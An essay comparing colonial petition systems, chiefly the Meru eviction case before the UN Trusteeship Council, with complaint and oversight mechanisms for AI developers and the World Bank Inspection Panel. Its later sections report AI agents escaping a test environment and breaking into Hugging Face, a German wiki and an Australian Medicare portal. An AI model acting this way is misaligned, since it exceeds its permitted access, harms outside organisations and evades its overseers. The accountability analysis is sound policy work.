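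The Council's figures therefore cannot provide even a success rate comparable to Pedersen's estimate that the League's Commission upheld about a tenth of petitions. Measuring how often petitioning worked would require following individual petitions back to the territory. One from Tanganyika shows how far a favourable resolution could be from redress.

### The Meru lose Ngare Nanyuki

The Meru, a people of about 38,000, lived on the slopes of Mount Meru in northern Tanganyika. German settlers had taken much of their lower land before the First World War. Kirilo Japhet, secretary of the Meru Citizens' Union, later told the Trusteeship Council that under British rule his people had bought back two farms in the Ngare Nanyuki area, paying in shillings, cows and sheep between 1923 and 1939. He held up a book of receipts. His account is in the UN Trusteeship Council's *Official Records, Eleventh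 Session, 451st Meeting* (1952).

In 1947 a British land commission under Judge Wilson proposed giving the Meru some farms that Germans had owned and more land lower down the mountain at Kingori. In exchange, the Meru would leave Ngare Nanyuki, which would become part of a continuous block of European ranches. Britain approved the scheme and announced it in 1949.

By Japhet's account, local officials disagreed. In June 1950 a district commissioner told the Meru that he had checked the records and could not take land that really belonged to them. His predecessor then returned to the post and told them in February 1951 to leave. That July officials offered transport, help with building houses and a year free of tax, but Japhet, speaking for the tribe, refused the offer.

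A UN visiting mission reached the nearby town of Arusha on 14 September 1951 and accepted a petition from the Meru, but did not visit the land. The Meru asked the government to do nothing until the United Nations replied. The district commissioner answered on 31 October that the government "cannot wait for the decision of the United Nations".

Police moved in on 17 November. Japhet said about 120 of them arrested people and set fire to houses, some with animals still inside. Britain denied brutality and wanton destruction. It estimated that the move affected about 1,500 people, while the petitioners said 3,000.

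Britain sent its comments on the petition to New York on 22 December, five weeks after the evictions began. It argued that the petitioners could speak at most for the people of Ngare Nanyuki, not for the whole tribe (UN Trusteeship Council, *Petition from Representatives of the Wa-Meru Tribe Concerning Tanganyika*, 1952). The Council's procedure gave a trustee time to answer a complaint but did not require it to hold off in the meantime. Britain had already moved the Meru before the Council could consider the evictions.

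### Japhet at the United Nations

The Meru sent one delegate to New York, a Mr. Seaton, and then collected money to send Japhet too. Japhet told the UN Trusteeship Council that officials took away the collection permits and the lists of contributors, had a plain-clothes detective follow him, and kept telling him that the journey was pointless. On 11 July 1952 the Chief Secretary of Tanganyika telegraphed that the petitions committee in New York had adopted a resolution two days earlier, which "concludes the matter".

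Japhet went anyway and addressed the Council in Swahili on 21 July, with Seaton interpreting. The president that day was Khalidy of Iraq, who had argued in 1947 for letting inhabitants petition the UN directly.

Hansard (1952) printed the Council's resolution on 30 July. The Council regretted that Britain had found it necessary to move any of the Meru, and regretted the use of force. It wanted Britain not to move any settled African community in future without "a clear expression of their collective consent". It also urged Britain to pay generous compensation, help build new huts and do more to control the tsetse fly, which spreads disease among cattle and people. Japhet had complained that Kingori was full of tsetse flies, and the Council evidently saw some merit in his complaint.

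But the Council also accepted that the wider scheme benefited most Africans in the area. It recommended an "educational campaign" to convince the Meru of the merits of moving, and did not ask Britain to return the land.

One way to measure the system would be to sort resolutions by whether the Council referred petitioners to the trustee's reply, asked for information or recommended action. The Council did all three in its Meru resolution. A researcher counting recommendations would record a success, but the Meru had asked to keep their land, and Japhet had already refused the kind of help the Council now recommended.

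### The vote in the Fourth Committee

Japhet and Seaton tried again that autumn before the UN General Assembly's Fourth Committee. The Assembly's *Official Records, Seventh Session, Fourth Committee, 287th Meeting* (1952) contain both sides of the 1 December argument.

Mathieson, representing Britain, said the Meru were part of a territory of eight million Africans, with a growing population and limited land. He said Europeans had given up more land under the scheme than Africans had. He described Ngare Nanyuki as rather infertile and best suited to large-scale ranching, which needed a continuous block of land to keep herds free of disease. Kingori, he said, now had piped water, a veterinary station and an agricultural officer. He added that an African chief had proposed the motion approving the policy in Tanganyika's Legislative Council.

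Japhet had spoken first, answering delegates' questions. He had told them that Kingori had no river and, even with these improvements, was still the worse land. He thought the move served only the Europeans, one of whom typically occupied enough land to support about 2,000 Africans. The courts could not help, because the government had passed a special law for the eviction. Africans also had no official council of their own where they could take such a dispute. The chief's support therefore carries less weight, since Africans had not elected him to the Legislative Council.

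Much of this dispute concerned soil and water, which an independent inspector could have examined. The harder question was whether a trustee may move a community against its will for the benefit of the whole territory. Britain thought it could. The Trusteeship Council had just recommended that Britain not do so again, but the recommendation did not reverse the move Britain had already made.

The Fourth Committee went further, voting by 32 to 17, with three abstentions, to invite Britain to return the land, the Colonial Secretary, Oliver Lyttelton, told the Commons (Hansard). A resolution on the trusteeship system needed two-thirds of the votes cast in the full Assembly, so the same result there would have fallen one vote short. Lyttelton added that the trusteeship agreement gave Britain full powers of administration in any case.

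The Assembly ultimately recommended no restoration, according to CIA's *Meru*, which is unsympathetic to Japhet. *The legacy of Japheti Kirillo and the Meru land case, politics*, an opinion piece in the Tanzanian newspaper The Citizen, claims that the UN resolved in favour of the Meru and that Britain ignored it. The claim fits the committee's vote but not the outcome in the Assembly.

Meanwhile the land was going to settlers. Japhet told the committee that in March 1952 the government had announced it would sell about 78,000 acres to thirteen Europeans. By December none had begun to cultivate, though two had sent in cattle. A year later the Meru Citizens' Union petitioned again, accusing officials of destroying coffee trees and crops along the boundary of a settler's farm. Lyttelton replied that the settler was taking legal action against squatters on land he had owned for over thirty years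 (Hansard, 1953).

### Redress, publicity or organisation?

One view is that the petition system worked as the Charter implied, with trustees complying when the Council made recommendations on inhabitants' complaints. If so, trustees should have acted on the specific points the Council raised, and more often than in similar cases where the Council only passed on the trustee's reply. What happened to the land at Ngare Nanyuki counts against this view. The compensation might support it if families received more after July 1952 than Britain had offered before, which the government's accounts would show.

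The resolution could also have helped people other than the Meru. If officials in Tanganyika began to seek consent before moving communities, Japhet's petition did change British conduct, though too late for the Meru. A list of later removals, with the reasons officials gave for going ahead or stopping, would show whether this happened.

Another explanation is that petitions worked through publicity, because trustees cared about their reputations. The Meru case provides better evidence for this. Mathieson told the Fourth Committee that the Tanganyika government had issued a White Paper, an official defence of its policy, to calm disquiet in the territory over news of what the petitioners were saying in New York. He also asked delegates not to force Britain to choose between abandoning its policy and defying an Assembly resolution, which he would have had no reason to do if the government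 did not care about its reputation.

In London, the Labour MP Fenner Brockway raised the case in March 1952, citing a Nairobi barrister's report that homes had burned and that old people and a three-day-old baby had died during the removals (Hansard). In July he put it to Lyttelton that the UN's visiting mission had advised against eviction because Africans opposed it (Hansard). A newspaper report that year, *People driven from land, African leader will appeal to UN*, covered Japhet's stop in London and accused the Governor of keeping the story from the British public.

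All this made Britain explain itself but not reverse the eviction. If publicity was what moved trustees, they should have given way most often where newspapers and parliaments took up a case, even when the Council's resolution was mild, and sometimes before the Council voted. Pedersen found a reform of this kind in Hong Kong. Her general judgement was that the League made colonial government a subject of international argument without making it much better, which would also describe what happened over Ngare Nanyuki.

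A third possibility is that petitioning mattered mostly because it helped the petitioners organise. To send a delegate abroad, the Meru had to hold meetings, agree on a spokesman and raise money across the tribe. In December 1952 Japhet said that the unofficial Tanganyika African Association was not yet completely organised or representative of every tribe. According to The Citizen, he then consulted Julius Nyerere and other leaders of the association, who supported his tour of the country to speak about the land case. The case became a rallying point for the nationalist movement, and Nyerere's party, TANU, was founded in 1954.

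The historian Thomas Spear makes the strongest claim, writing that the case "rang the death knell for colonialism in Tanzania" (quoted in nTZ's *Meru Land Case*). That is a lot to attribute to one eviction. Even if he is right, the burning of their houses might have turned the Meru into nationalists without the United Nations being involved. Comparing the Meru with communities that lost land but never petitioned would help test this, as would checking whether TANU recruited faster where Japhet had spoken.

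These explanations can all be true of the same petition, since a delegate who finds allies in London also gets more publicity. On the evidence from 1952, the Meru gained an audience and probably a stronger movement, but not the one thing they had asked for. The Samoans got more redress, from a trustee that was already inclined to agree with them.

The petitions committee adopted its text twelve days before Japhet spoke. Comparing that text with the Council's final resolution would be fairly easy and could resolve some of the remaining uncertainty. If the two are the same, his speech did not affect the wording, though it may have had other effects.

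### Colonies without a Trusteeship Council

The fact that all eleven trust territories left colonial rule or joined another state is weak evidence that the system worked. Many ordinary colonies became independent in the same years, although their inhabitants had no right to petition the Council and received no visiting missions.

| Trust territory | Independence | Neighbouring colony of the same power | Independence |
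|---|---|---|---|
| Tanganyika (Britain) | December 1961 | Uganda | October 1962 |
| | | Kenya | December 1963 |
| French Cameroons | January 1960 | Gabon | August 1960 |
| French Togoland | April 1960 | Dahomey, now Benin | August 1960 |
| Ruanda-Urundi (Belgium) | July 1962 | Belgian Congo | June 1960 |
| New Guinea (Australia) | September 1975 | Papua | September 1975 |

The British and French trust territories in the table became independent between three months and two years before the ordinary colonies they are compared with. Belgium's colony became independent two years before its trust territory, and Australia's two territories became independent together as one country. If petitions and visits had been essential to independence, the ordinary colonies should have lagged much further behind. More general causes, such as the growth of nationalist parties and European governments' declining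 will to keep their territories, probably explain most of the timing.

The gaps that do exist are hard to interpret. Kenya had many more European settlers than Tanganyika and went through a long armed revolt in the 1950s, so it might well have become independent later even if both had been trust territories.

The comparison could also understate what trusteeship did, because neighbours influenced each other. The trusteeship agreement for the trust territory of Somaliland promised independence after ten years, in 1960. Britain gave its neighbouring colony, British Somaliland, independence a few days earlier so that the two could unite. Britain was keeping to a date that the UN had set for the trust territory, but in the comparison British Somaliland counts as a colony that became independent just as early without the UN.

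Most of the 4,500 individual petitions concerned the petitioners' own grievances, so independence is the wrong measure of their effect. A better test would compare people whom British officials removed from their land in Tanganyika with people removed in Kenya during the same years, under the same Colonial Office. If the Tanganyikans more often kept their land or received better compensation, the right to petition would be one plausible reason.

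Another way to judge the effect of a hearing could be to compare how France later treated petitioners who narrowly won one from the Council and those who narrowly failed, since the two groups may have had much the same case. The Council turned down one request for a hearing from the French Cameroons on a tie in 1955, and three more in November 1958 by one or two votes. However, there were very few such petitioners, and the three refused in 1958 had already spoken at length to the Fourth Committee.

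## To whom can people complain about developers that say they act for humanity?

Kirilo Japhet failed to recover his people's land, but he could complain to the Trusteeship Council. No comparable body supervises OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, or Anthropic, which makes Claude. Both say they develop artificial intelligence (AI) for the benefit of humanity. People with a complaint have to choose among state attorneys general, courts, European regulators and their own legislators, each of which deals with only part of the problem.

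### Promises and the people who can enforce them

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that the company's "first commitment is to build AI in service of humanity", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI's 2018 charter describes a fiduciary duty to humanity, the kind of duty a trustee owes a beneficiary. Anthropic says its purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

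Both companies have built these promises into their legal structure. Since a restructuring in 2025, a charity called the OpenAI Foundation has controlled the business, OpenAI Group. OpenAI Group and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, companies that can make profits for shareholders but whose directors must also weigh a stated public benefit. Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose some of its directors.

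The public cannot enforce these commitments. Both businesses are Delaware corporations, and under Delaware law their directors owe no duty to outsiders merely for standing to gain from the public benefit. Only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to make directors consider that benefit. When Anthropic described its trust in 2023, only the company and sufficiently large groups of its shareholders could enforce the trust's terms. The trustees can use their power over the board if they think the directors are neglecting the mission, but their job is to choose directors, not to decide complaints from the public.

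OpenAI's charity is subject to a stronger check. Attorneys general, the chief law officers of American states, enforce the purposes of charities on the public's behalf. The attorneys general of Delaware and California reviewed OpenAI's restructuring and attached conditions to it. Members of the public generally have no standing, or right to sue. California makes exceptions for insiders such as directors, people with a property or contractual interest in the charity's assets, and anyone the attorney general authorises to sue. The usual justification for restricting standing is that anyone could otherwise sue a charity meant to benefit everyone. This rule leaves two elected officials to decide whether to act, although most of the people OpenAI claims to serve cannot vote in either state.

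### California sues

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in September and sued OpenAI on 16 November. He alleges that the company tested models it knew were dangerous without adequate safeguards and misled the public about it. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) notes that no court has tested these allegations.

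The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the Foundation as one of the defendants, but it relies on state laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances rather than trying to enforce the Foundation's charitable purpose. Bonta could have used the same laws against a company that had made no promises to humanity. He wants a judge to order changes in OpenAI's conduct and make it give up profits from the practices he objects to, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). A court could grant all of this without deciding whether OpenAI had kept to its mission.

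Unlike the Trusteeship Council, an attorney general can demand documents and ask a court for a binding order, though the documents may still be hard to get. According to The Vanguard USA, Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI in September, and his complaint accuses the company of responding with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office and objects that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

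Bonta does not share all the interests of everyone OpenAI might affect. AI investment has helped California move from a large budget deficit to a surplus, and OpenAI and Anthropic account for half of that investment, according to the Los Angeles Times. Bonta still sued OpenAI, and TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reports that he had also said in September that his office was examining Anthropic.

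At least eight other states were already suing OpenAI over harm that they say ChatGPT does to children and vulnerable adults. People who are injured can also bring ordinary lawsuits in their own name. OpenAI's promises to humanity make little difference to these claims.

### Musk's case about the mission

One court case did concern whether OpenAI had broken its promise. The plaintiff, Elon Musk, had helped found the organisation and put $38 million into it in its first years. He accused its leaders of breaching a charitable trust by turning to profit. He wanted the court to remove Altman and undo the 2025 restructuring. He also sought $150 billion in damages for a charitable trust, according to Fortune (2026).

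After a three-week trial in Oakland, California, the nine jurors took less than two hours on 18 May 2026 to find that Musk had sued too late. The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'* gives the time limits as three years for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the verdict was advisory, but the judge accepted it and dismissed the claims.

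The jurors did not decide whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission, because the question about timing came first on the verdict form, according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). The verdict therefore did not clear OpenAI of the allegation. It also gave no rights to people who had never donated, since it found only that a large donor had waited too long to sue.

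The case is still open. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese-language review of the case to October 2026, explains that Musk asked for a separate final judgment on the charitable claims so he could appeal immediately. The court had not granted one, and he had not filed a notice of appeal. The two sides were also litigating over competition law.

In July the judge appointed a mediator, whose remit includes "all claims that have not reached Final Judgment", according to MLex (2026). The charitable claims appear to be among them. Mediation is confidential and Musk owns a competing AI developer, so two commercial rivals could privately settle a dispute about what OpenAI owes to everybody.

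### Complaining in Europe

Article 85 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, lets any person or organisation with grounds to think that someone has infringed the Act complain to a market surveillance authority, the national body that checks whether products follow the rules. The authority must take complaints into account, but the article does not entitle the complainant to a ruling.

This procedure suits complaints about a particular product, such as recruitment software that screens out disabled applicants. It is much less useful against the developer of a general-purpose model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, which other companies can adapt to many uses. Only the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, can enforce the special duties of these developers.

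Article 89 of the EU AI Act gives a right to complain to the AI Office about these developers only to "downstream providers", companies that build AI systems on someone else's model. A firm that sells hospital software based on an OpenAI model could complain that OpenAI had not given it the required documentation. A patient at the hospital could also write to the AI Office, but Article 89 would not entitle them to have the letter treated as a complaint.

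Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties by demanding documents, testing a model itself, and ordering a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. It can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The main weakness of the European system is that the people with the least technical knowledge and the fewest commercial ties to a developer have the weakest right to start a case.

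The Commission does not have to wait for complaints, because Article 55 requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents to its AI Office "without undue delay". The code of practice that accompanies the Act sets the deadlines, which Fortune (2026) gives as fifteen days, or two for the most severe incidents.

In September 2026 the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent it a report about agents that had hijacked a German wiki. It would not say when the report had arrived, so outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI had met the deadline. No US law required OpenAI to disclose such incidents. Fortune reported that two members of Congress had asked the company after the Hugging Face attack whether it knew of similar cases, and that one of them said it had refused to answer.

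### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with roughly the access employees have. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had started giving such access to METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors. The table gives the tasks and terms of both companies' evaluators.

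| Evaluator | Where | Task | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Assess the risks of its models and publish the results | Six staff with company hardware and office space |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | Review the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in a risk report | Needs approval to publish |
| Accenture, through its AI business Faculty | Anthropic | Test models and safeguards | Anthropic pays; early stage |
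| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Find out whether models could covertly work against their developers | Six staff for four months; two public reports |
| METR | OpenAI | Look for misbehaviour in the largest training run of its kind, and test monitoring | Narrower than METR's own proposal |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Check OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour | Six weeks on site |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Analyse the inner workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers; some publication |

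The companies choose their evaluators. Anthropic's standard for independence is that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they examine. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Accenture already runs a joint business group with Anthropic. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI also approves individual members of the research teams in many cases.

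METR has its best terms at Anthropic. It has roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, except that it cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can demand narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public without revealing what they cover, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The same report says that both companies had wanted significant control over what evaluators published in the negotiation that preceded these terms.

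OpenAI's evaluators have less freedom. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's terms for using what employees tell it. Apollo can publish such information only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer tells Apollo that managers ignored a warning, and no document confirms this, OpenAI can keep the claim out of Apollo's report by declining to attest to it. Apollo may then say that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions.

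The engineer might also hesitate to speak. *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio, 2026) reports that OpenAI keeps a list of employees whom Apollo may talk to, and that if anyone else approaches the evaluators, they must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. This condition has much the same drawback as the UN rule that visiting missions had to give local officials a copy of every petition they accepted. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of OpenAI's assessors can read the company's internal messages either.

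OpenAI responds that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also says that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list. Mowshowitz welcomes the scheme because nobody forced OpenAI to work with such credible partners. But he thinks it falls short of what Altman pledged on 12 September, and the published terms support his view, because they let OpenAI decide which employees the assessors can talk to, and an employee with ordinary access would not be restricted in that way.

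Even limited inspection can produce information that no outsider could get by complaining. After the Hugging Face attack, two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit spent six days at OpenAI and published a critical report. According to Mother Jones, they had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered less reliable than human researchers. Apollo Research's four months should allow a more careful study. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the organization's right to explain publicly the limits of its work an essential part of the agreement.

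By mid-November METR had been inside Anthropic for about a month, while OpenAI's scheme was only starting. OpenAI wrote that it "intend[ed]" to conduct METR's two assessments, and its agreement on the second was only preliminary. The evaluators' tasks are also purely technical, and none of them has the job, as a visiting mission did, of receiving complaints from the people the models affect.

### Who knew about the Medicare portal?

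In June 2026 OpenAI gave a research task about spending on medicine to an agent that lacked the usual safeguards of its public models. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI described the data as aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

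The chronology in the table comes mainly from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on almost 100 pages of official emails and text messages.

| Date in Australia, 2026 | Event | Who now knew |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June (18 June in the US) | The agent breaks into the portal | Nobody, by OpenAI's account |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach during a review of past agent activity | OpenAI |
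| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox for security tips at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | Still only OpenAI, because nobody noticed the email that day |
| 11 September | Agency staff find the email in a daily sweep | The agency's cybersecurity team |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness and takes the portal offline | Senior managers and the Australian Signals Directorate, an intelligence agency |
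| 17 September | The agency briefs advisers to the responsible minister, Katy Gallagher | The minister's office |
| 19 September | Gallagher's team tells other ministers' offices | The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute |
| Late September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces the breach at a press conference in New York | The public |

OpenAI caused most of the delay. It took about eight weeks to notice what its agent had done, and another four to tell anyone in Australia. The agency then took five days to confirm the problem and shut down the portal, which seems reasonable for a tip that arrived in a public inbox.

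The government was in less of a hurry to tell the public. On 18 September the agency's information security chief wrote that he would ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the breach "without mutual agreement". He may have wanted time to secure the system first, and officials considered the incident minor. Still, for several days the company and the government discussed how to disclose the breach while the people who use Medicare knew nothing about it.

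No Australian could have complained in July or August, because nobody outside OpenAI knew what had happened, whereas the planters of Loum knew that soldiers had taken their money. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" if the company had not sent its email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

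### What the hearing obtained

Kwon made this admission on 6 October in Sydney, before a parliamentary committee on AI whose members came from the governing party, the opposition and the independents. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Altman had declined to appear. But Kwon was senior enough to answer for the company, and he opened with an apology.

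Kwon also told the committee that OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting anyone. When asked why it had not gone straight to ministers, he said that staff had thought of the breach as a technical matter and had looked for technical counterparts. He accepted that neither reason was good enough.

Kwon's promises were more useful because outsiders could check some of them. OpenAI would notify affected organisations immediately, even with partial information, and would review its agents' activity back to November 2025. It had also begun to monitor models in real time during training. Kwon told the committee that this monitoring had already let OpenAI warn the government of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. That was much faster than twelve weeks, although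 the committee had only the company's account of how the alarm worked.

The hearing was probably not the only cause of these changes. OpenAI had started its review of past incidents after the Hugging Face attack, and it warned New South Wales the week before Kwon testified. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that by then Albanese had criticised the company in public and set up a taskforce, and the Australian Signals Directorate was helping with a forensic investigation. The prospect of questions in parliament may have added to the pressure. The hearing made OpenAI commit itself on the record, in front of people who could call it back or change the law.

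Parliament got the detailed chronology from the government, not from OpenAI. Senator Fatima Payman asked for the correspondence, and Gallagher tabled it on 23 November. It shows how long the warning took to reach the Prime Minister's office, which the public would have been unlikely to learn from OpenAI.

The committee did not obtain an order or a penalty. In October the government was still considering whether the breach had violated Australian law, and whether to require companies to report such incidents. Kwon said OpenAI would welcome such a requirement. By the end of November the government was planning AI safety legislation for 2027, so until then Australians would depend mainly on OpenAI's promise to tell them about such incidents.

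## Which lessons carry over to AI, and where does the comparison fail?

A parliament can question OpenAI about one serious breach, but it cannot hold a hearing for everyone with a complaint about an AI developer. Governments that wanted a permanent body for such complaints could learn from how the League of Nations and the United Nations handled petitions. That experience supports five rules about how complaints reach the body, who sits on it, what a hearing leads to, how inspectors work and how staff sort complaints that arrive in bulk.

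Published work on AI supports the rule about inspectors. Evaluators argued in an open letter that they should be independent of the companies they assess, and the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx has pointed out how little OpenAI's assessors can see. The other applications to AI are inferences from the colonial record and the more recent World Bank Inspection Panel.

### The World Bank Inspection Panel

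The World Bank lends to governments for projects such as roads and dams. In 1993, the year before the Trusteeship Council suspended its work, the Bank created the Inspection Panel so that people harmed by these projects could complain about the Bank. The Panel takes complaints directly and investigates on site. The League rejected both practices, so the Panel is a useful test of them.

Under the World Bank Inspection Panel's *Operating Procedures* (2025), two or more people in the country of a project can complain that it has harmed them or is likely to. They can write in their own language and send the complaint to Washington by post or email. They can also hand it to the Bank's local office, which gives them a receipt and forwards it unopened. The Panel rejects anonymous complaints, but if complainants ask, it will keep their names from the Bank and the government. Someone, not necessarily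 the complainants, must first have raised the problem with the Bank's management.

The three members of the World Bank's Inspection Panel each serve a single five-year term. They cannot have worked for the World Bank Group in the two years before their appointment and can never work for it afterwards. They investigate only whether the Bank broke its own policies and whether that caused harm. If a village floods because the government built a dam badly, but the Bank followed its policies, the Panel will report that the Bank did not cause the flood and will not analyse it further.

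The table combines these procedures with the resolution that the World Bank (2025) adopted in March of that year.

| Step | Time allowed | Who can stop or divert the complaint |
|---|---|---|
| The Panel decides whether to register the complaint | 15 business days | The Panel, if the complaint does not meet the conditions |
| The Bank's management replies | 21 business days | Nobody |
| The Panel recommends whether to investigate, normally after a field visit | 21 business days | The Panel |
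| The Bank's Board decides | 10 business days, or longer if a director wants a discussion | The Board, on technical grounds |
| The complainants and the borrowing government consider mediation | 30 business days | The two sides together, by reaching a settlement |
| The Panel investigates | About six months from its published plan | The borrowing country, by refusing inspection on its territory |
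| Management proposes an action plan | Six weeks | The Board, by rejecting the plan; the borrower, by refusing to cooperate |

The Inspection Panel's *Mandate and Procedures* page explains that no investigation can begin without the Board's approval. The Board's directors represent the Bank's member countries, including borrowers. But if the Panel recommends an investigation, the directors must authorise it without judging the merits, and can discuss only six technical conditions, such as whether there are at least two complainants. The borrowing country's power to refuse an inspection is harder to bypass. The Panel also cannot delay a project while it investigates, so a community could lose its land first, as the Meru did.

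The evidence on results is encouraging but thin. A task force engaged by the Bank's directors reviewed the Panel and two related bodies. Its *Draft Report for Public Consultation* (2026) concludes that all three were operating effectively. It reports that complainants and Bank staff generally regarded the Panel's investigations as fair, and that management had acted in numerous cases where the Panel found that the Bank had broken its policies. However, the task force described its assessment as mainly qualitative, sampled only two Panel investigations, and did not calculate how often complainants obtained redress.

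The task force also found that the Panel received fewer cases, relative to the size of the Bank's portfolio, than similar bodies at other development banks. Direct access to a supervisor is of little use to people who have never heard of it, and borrowers do not have to tell people that the Panel exists. Many people affected by a project do not even know that the World Bank is paying for it.

Outside observers are less satisfied. In Down To Earth's *The World Bank wants to change the way it manages complaints*, legal academics who helped create the Panel write that the Bank's complaint bodies have had "mixed success". *World Bank Group has a rare chance to fix its accountability system*, from the campaign group Bank Information Center, goes further and describes a "persistent inability to deliver remedy".

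On 8 June 2026 the Bank's directors voted to merge the Panel with the two related bodies, though all three continue to work under their existing rules for now. The World Bank (2026) promised that the new body's policies would not be weaker than the old ones. In *World Bank accountability mechanisms merger* (2026), the Bretton Woods Project doubts the claim that the merger strengthens accountability, and notes that the Bank has not yet developed those policies.

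### Complaints should not pass through the developer

The League made inhabitants petition through the government they were complaining about, and officials in at least one British territory refused to forward a petition. The UN solved this by accepting petitions directly. The Panel's procedure shows that a local office can receive complaints, as long as its staff cannot read them or decide which to send on. A person harmed by an AI system should likewise be able to write directly to the complaints body, which would ask the developer for an answer.

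Developers could object that they can fix most problems faster than an outside body, and that customer support questions would overwhelm such a body. According to the Task Force, the Panel similarly worries that if people no longer had to go to management first, cases the Bank's grievance service now handles could overwhelm it. The Task Force disagreed with the Panel's view that the Panel should be a last resort, partly because most comparable banks no longer treat their complaint bodies this way.

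Even if the worry is justified, the complaints body could ask people to contact the developer first without letting the developer control the complaint. It should exempt people who risk retaliation. UN visiting missions had to give the local authorities a copy of every petition they accepted, which endangered some petitioners. The Panel's practice of withholding names is safer, but it might not protect an AI engineer who reported that managers had ignored a warning, because the details could identify the engineer.

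### Developers should not hold half the votes

States that governed trust territories held half the seats on the Trusteeship Council. When a petitioner from the French Cameroons asked the Council to reconsider its refusal to hear him, his request failed on a six-to-six vote. If AI developers appointed half the members of a complaints body, their appointees could vote together to block any decision that needed a majority. The developers compete for customers, but they might well all oppose strict supervision.

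There is still a case for including people from the AI industry in a complaints body. Without them, it might misunderstand technical evidence or accept a poor excuse. Some representatives of administering states understood colonial government well and were willing to criticise it. Pierre Ryckmans of Belgium was on the mission that largely supported the Samoans, and Mason Sears of the United States backed the timetable for Tanganyika.

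But experts can advise without voting. The Panel's employment rules also offer a way to recruit people who know an institution well without leaving them dependent on it for their next job.

Independent investigators are not enough, however, if the organisation they investigate can overrule them. The Compliance Advisor Ombudsman (CAO), one of the bodies due to merge with the Panel, handles complaints about the International Finance Corporation (IFC), the World Bank's private investment arm. After a complaint in 2022 on behalf of 18 Cambodian borrowers, CAO found that IFC had broken its own policies when it invested in microfinance lenders. On 23 June 2026, IFC's Board approved a plan to help the 18 borrowers but "recognized that there has been no policy noncompliance", according to IFC (2026).

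Two days later, CAO's head, Janine Ferretti, announced that she would step down (Ferretti 2026, *Announcement of Resignation of CAO Director General, Janine Ferretti*). The Bank Information Center's *Statement on the World Bank Group Board's Interference with Independent Accountability* (2026) calls the Board's decision "a coup against the CAO". The Board may have had good reasons for reading the policy differently, but it did not give them in its public statement. An AI developer that thinks a finding is wrong should have to appeal to a court, not to its own directors.

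### A hearing should lead to a finding and redress

Kirilo Japhet got a hearing but did not get his people's land back, and many people who petitioned in writing were only referred to the trustee's reply. *The Concept of Accountability in World Politics and the Use of Force* says that people holding someone to account need both information and the ability to impose sanctions. A hearing can provide information, but it can't provide the ability to impose sanctions. A body for AI complaints should therefore publish a reasoned account of what happened, and a regulator or court should be able to make the developer act on it.

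The Panel only partly meets this standard. It can make findings but not recommendations. The Bank's management writes the action plan, and the directors normally cannot ask the Panel for its view of the plan, except on whether management properly consulted the complainants.

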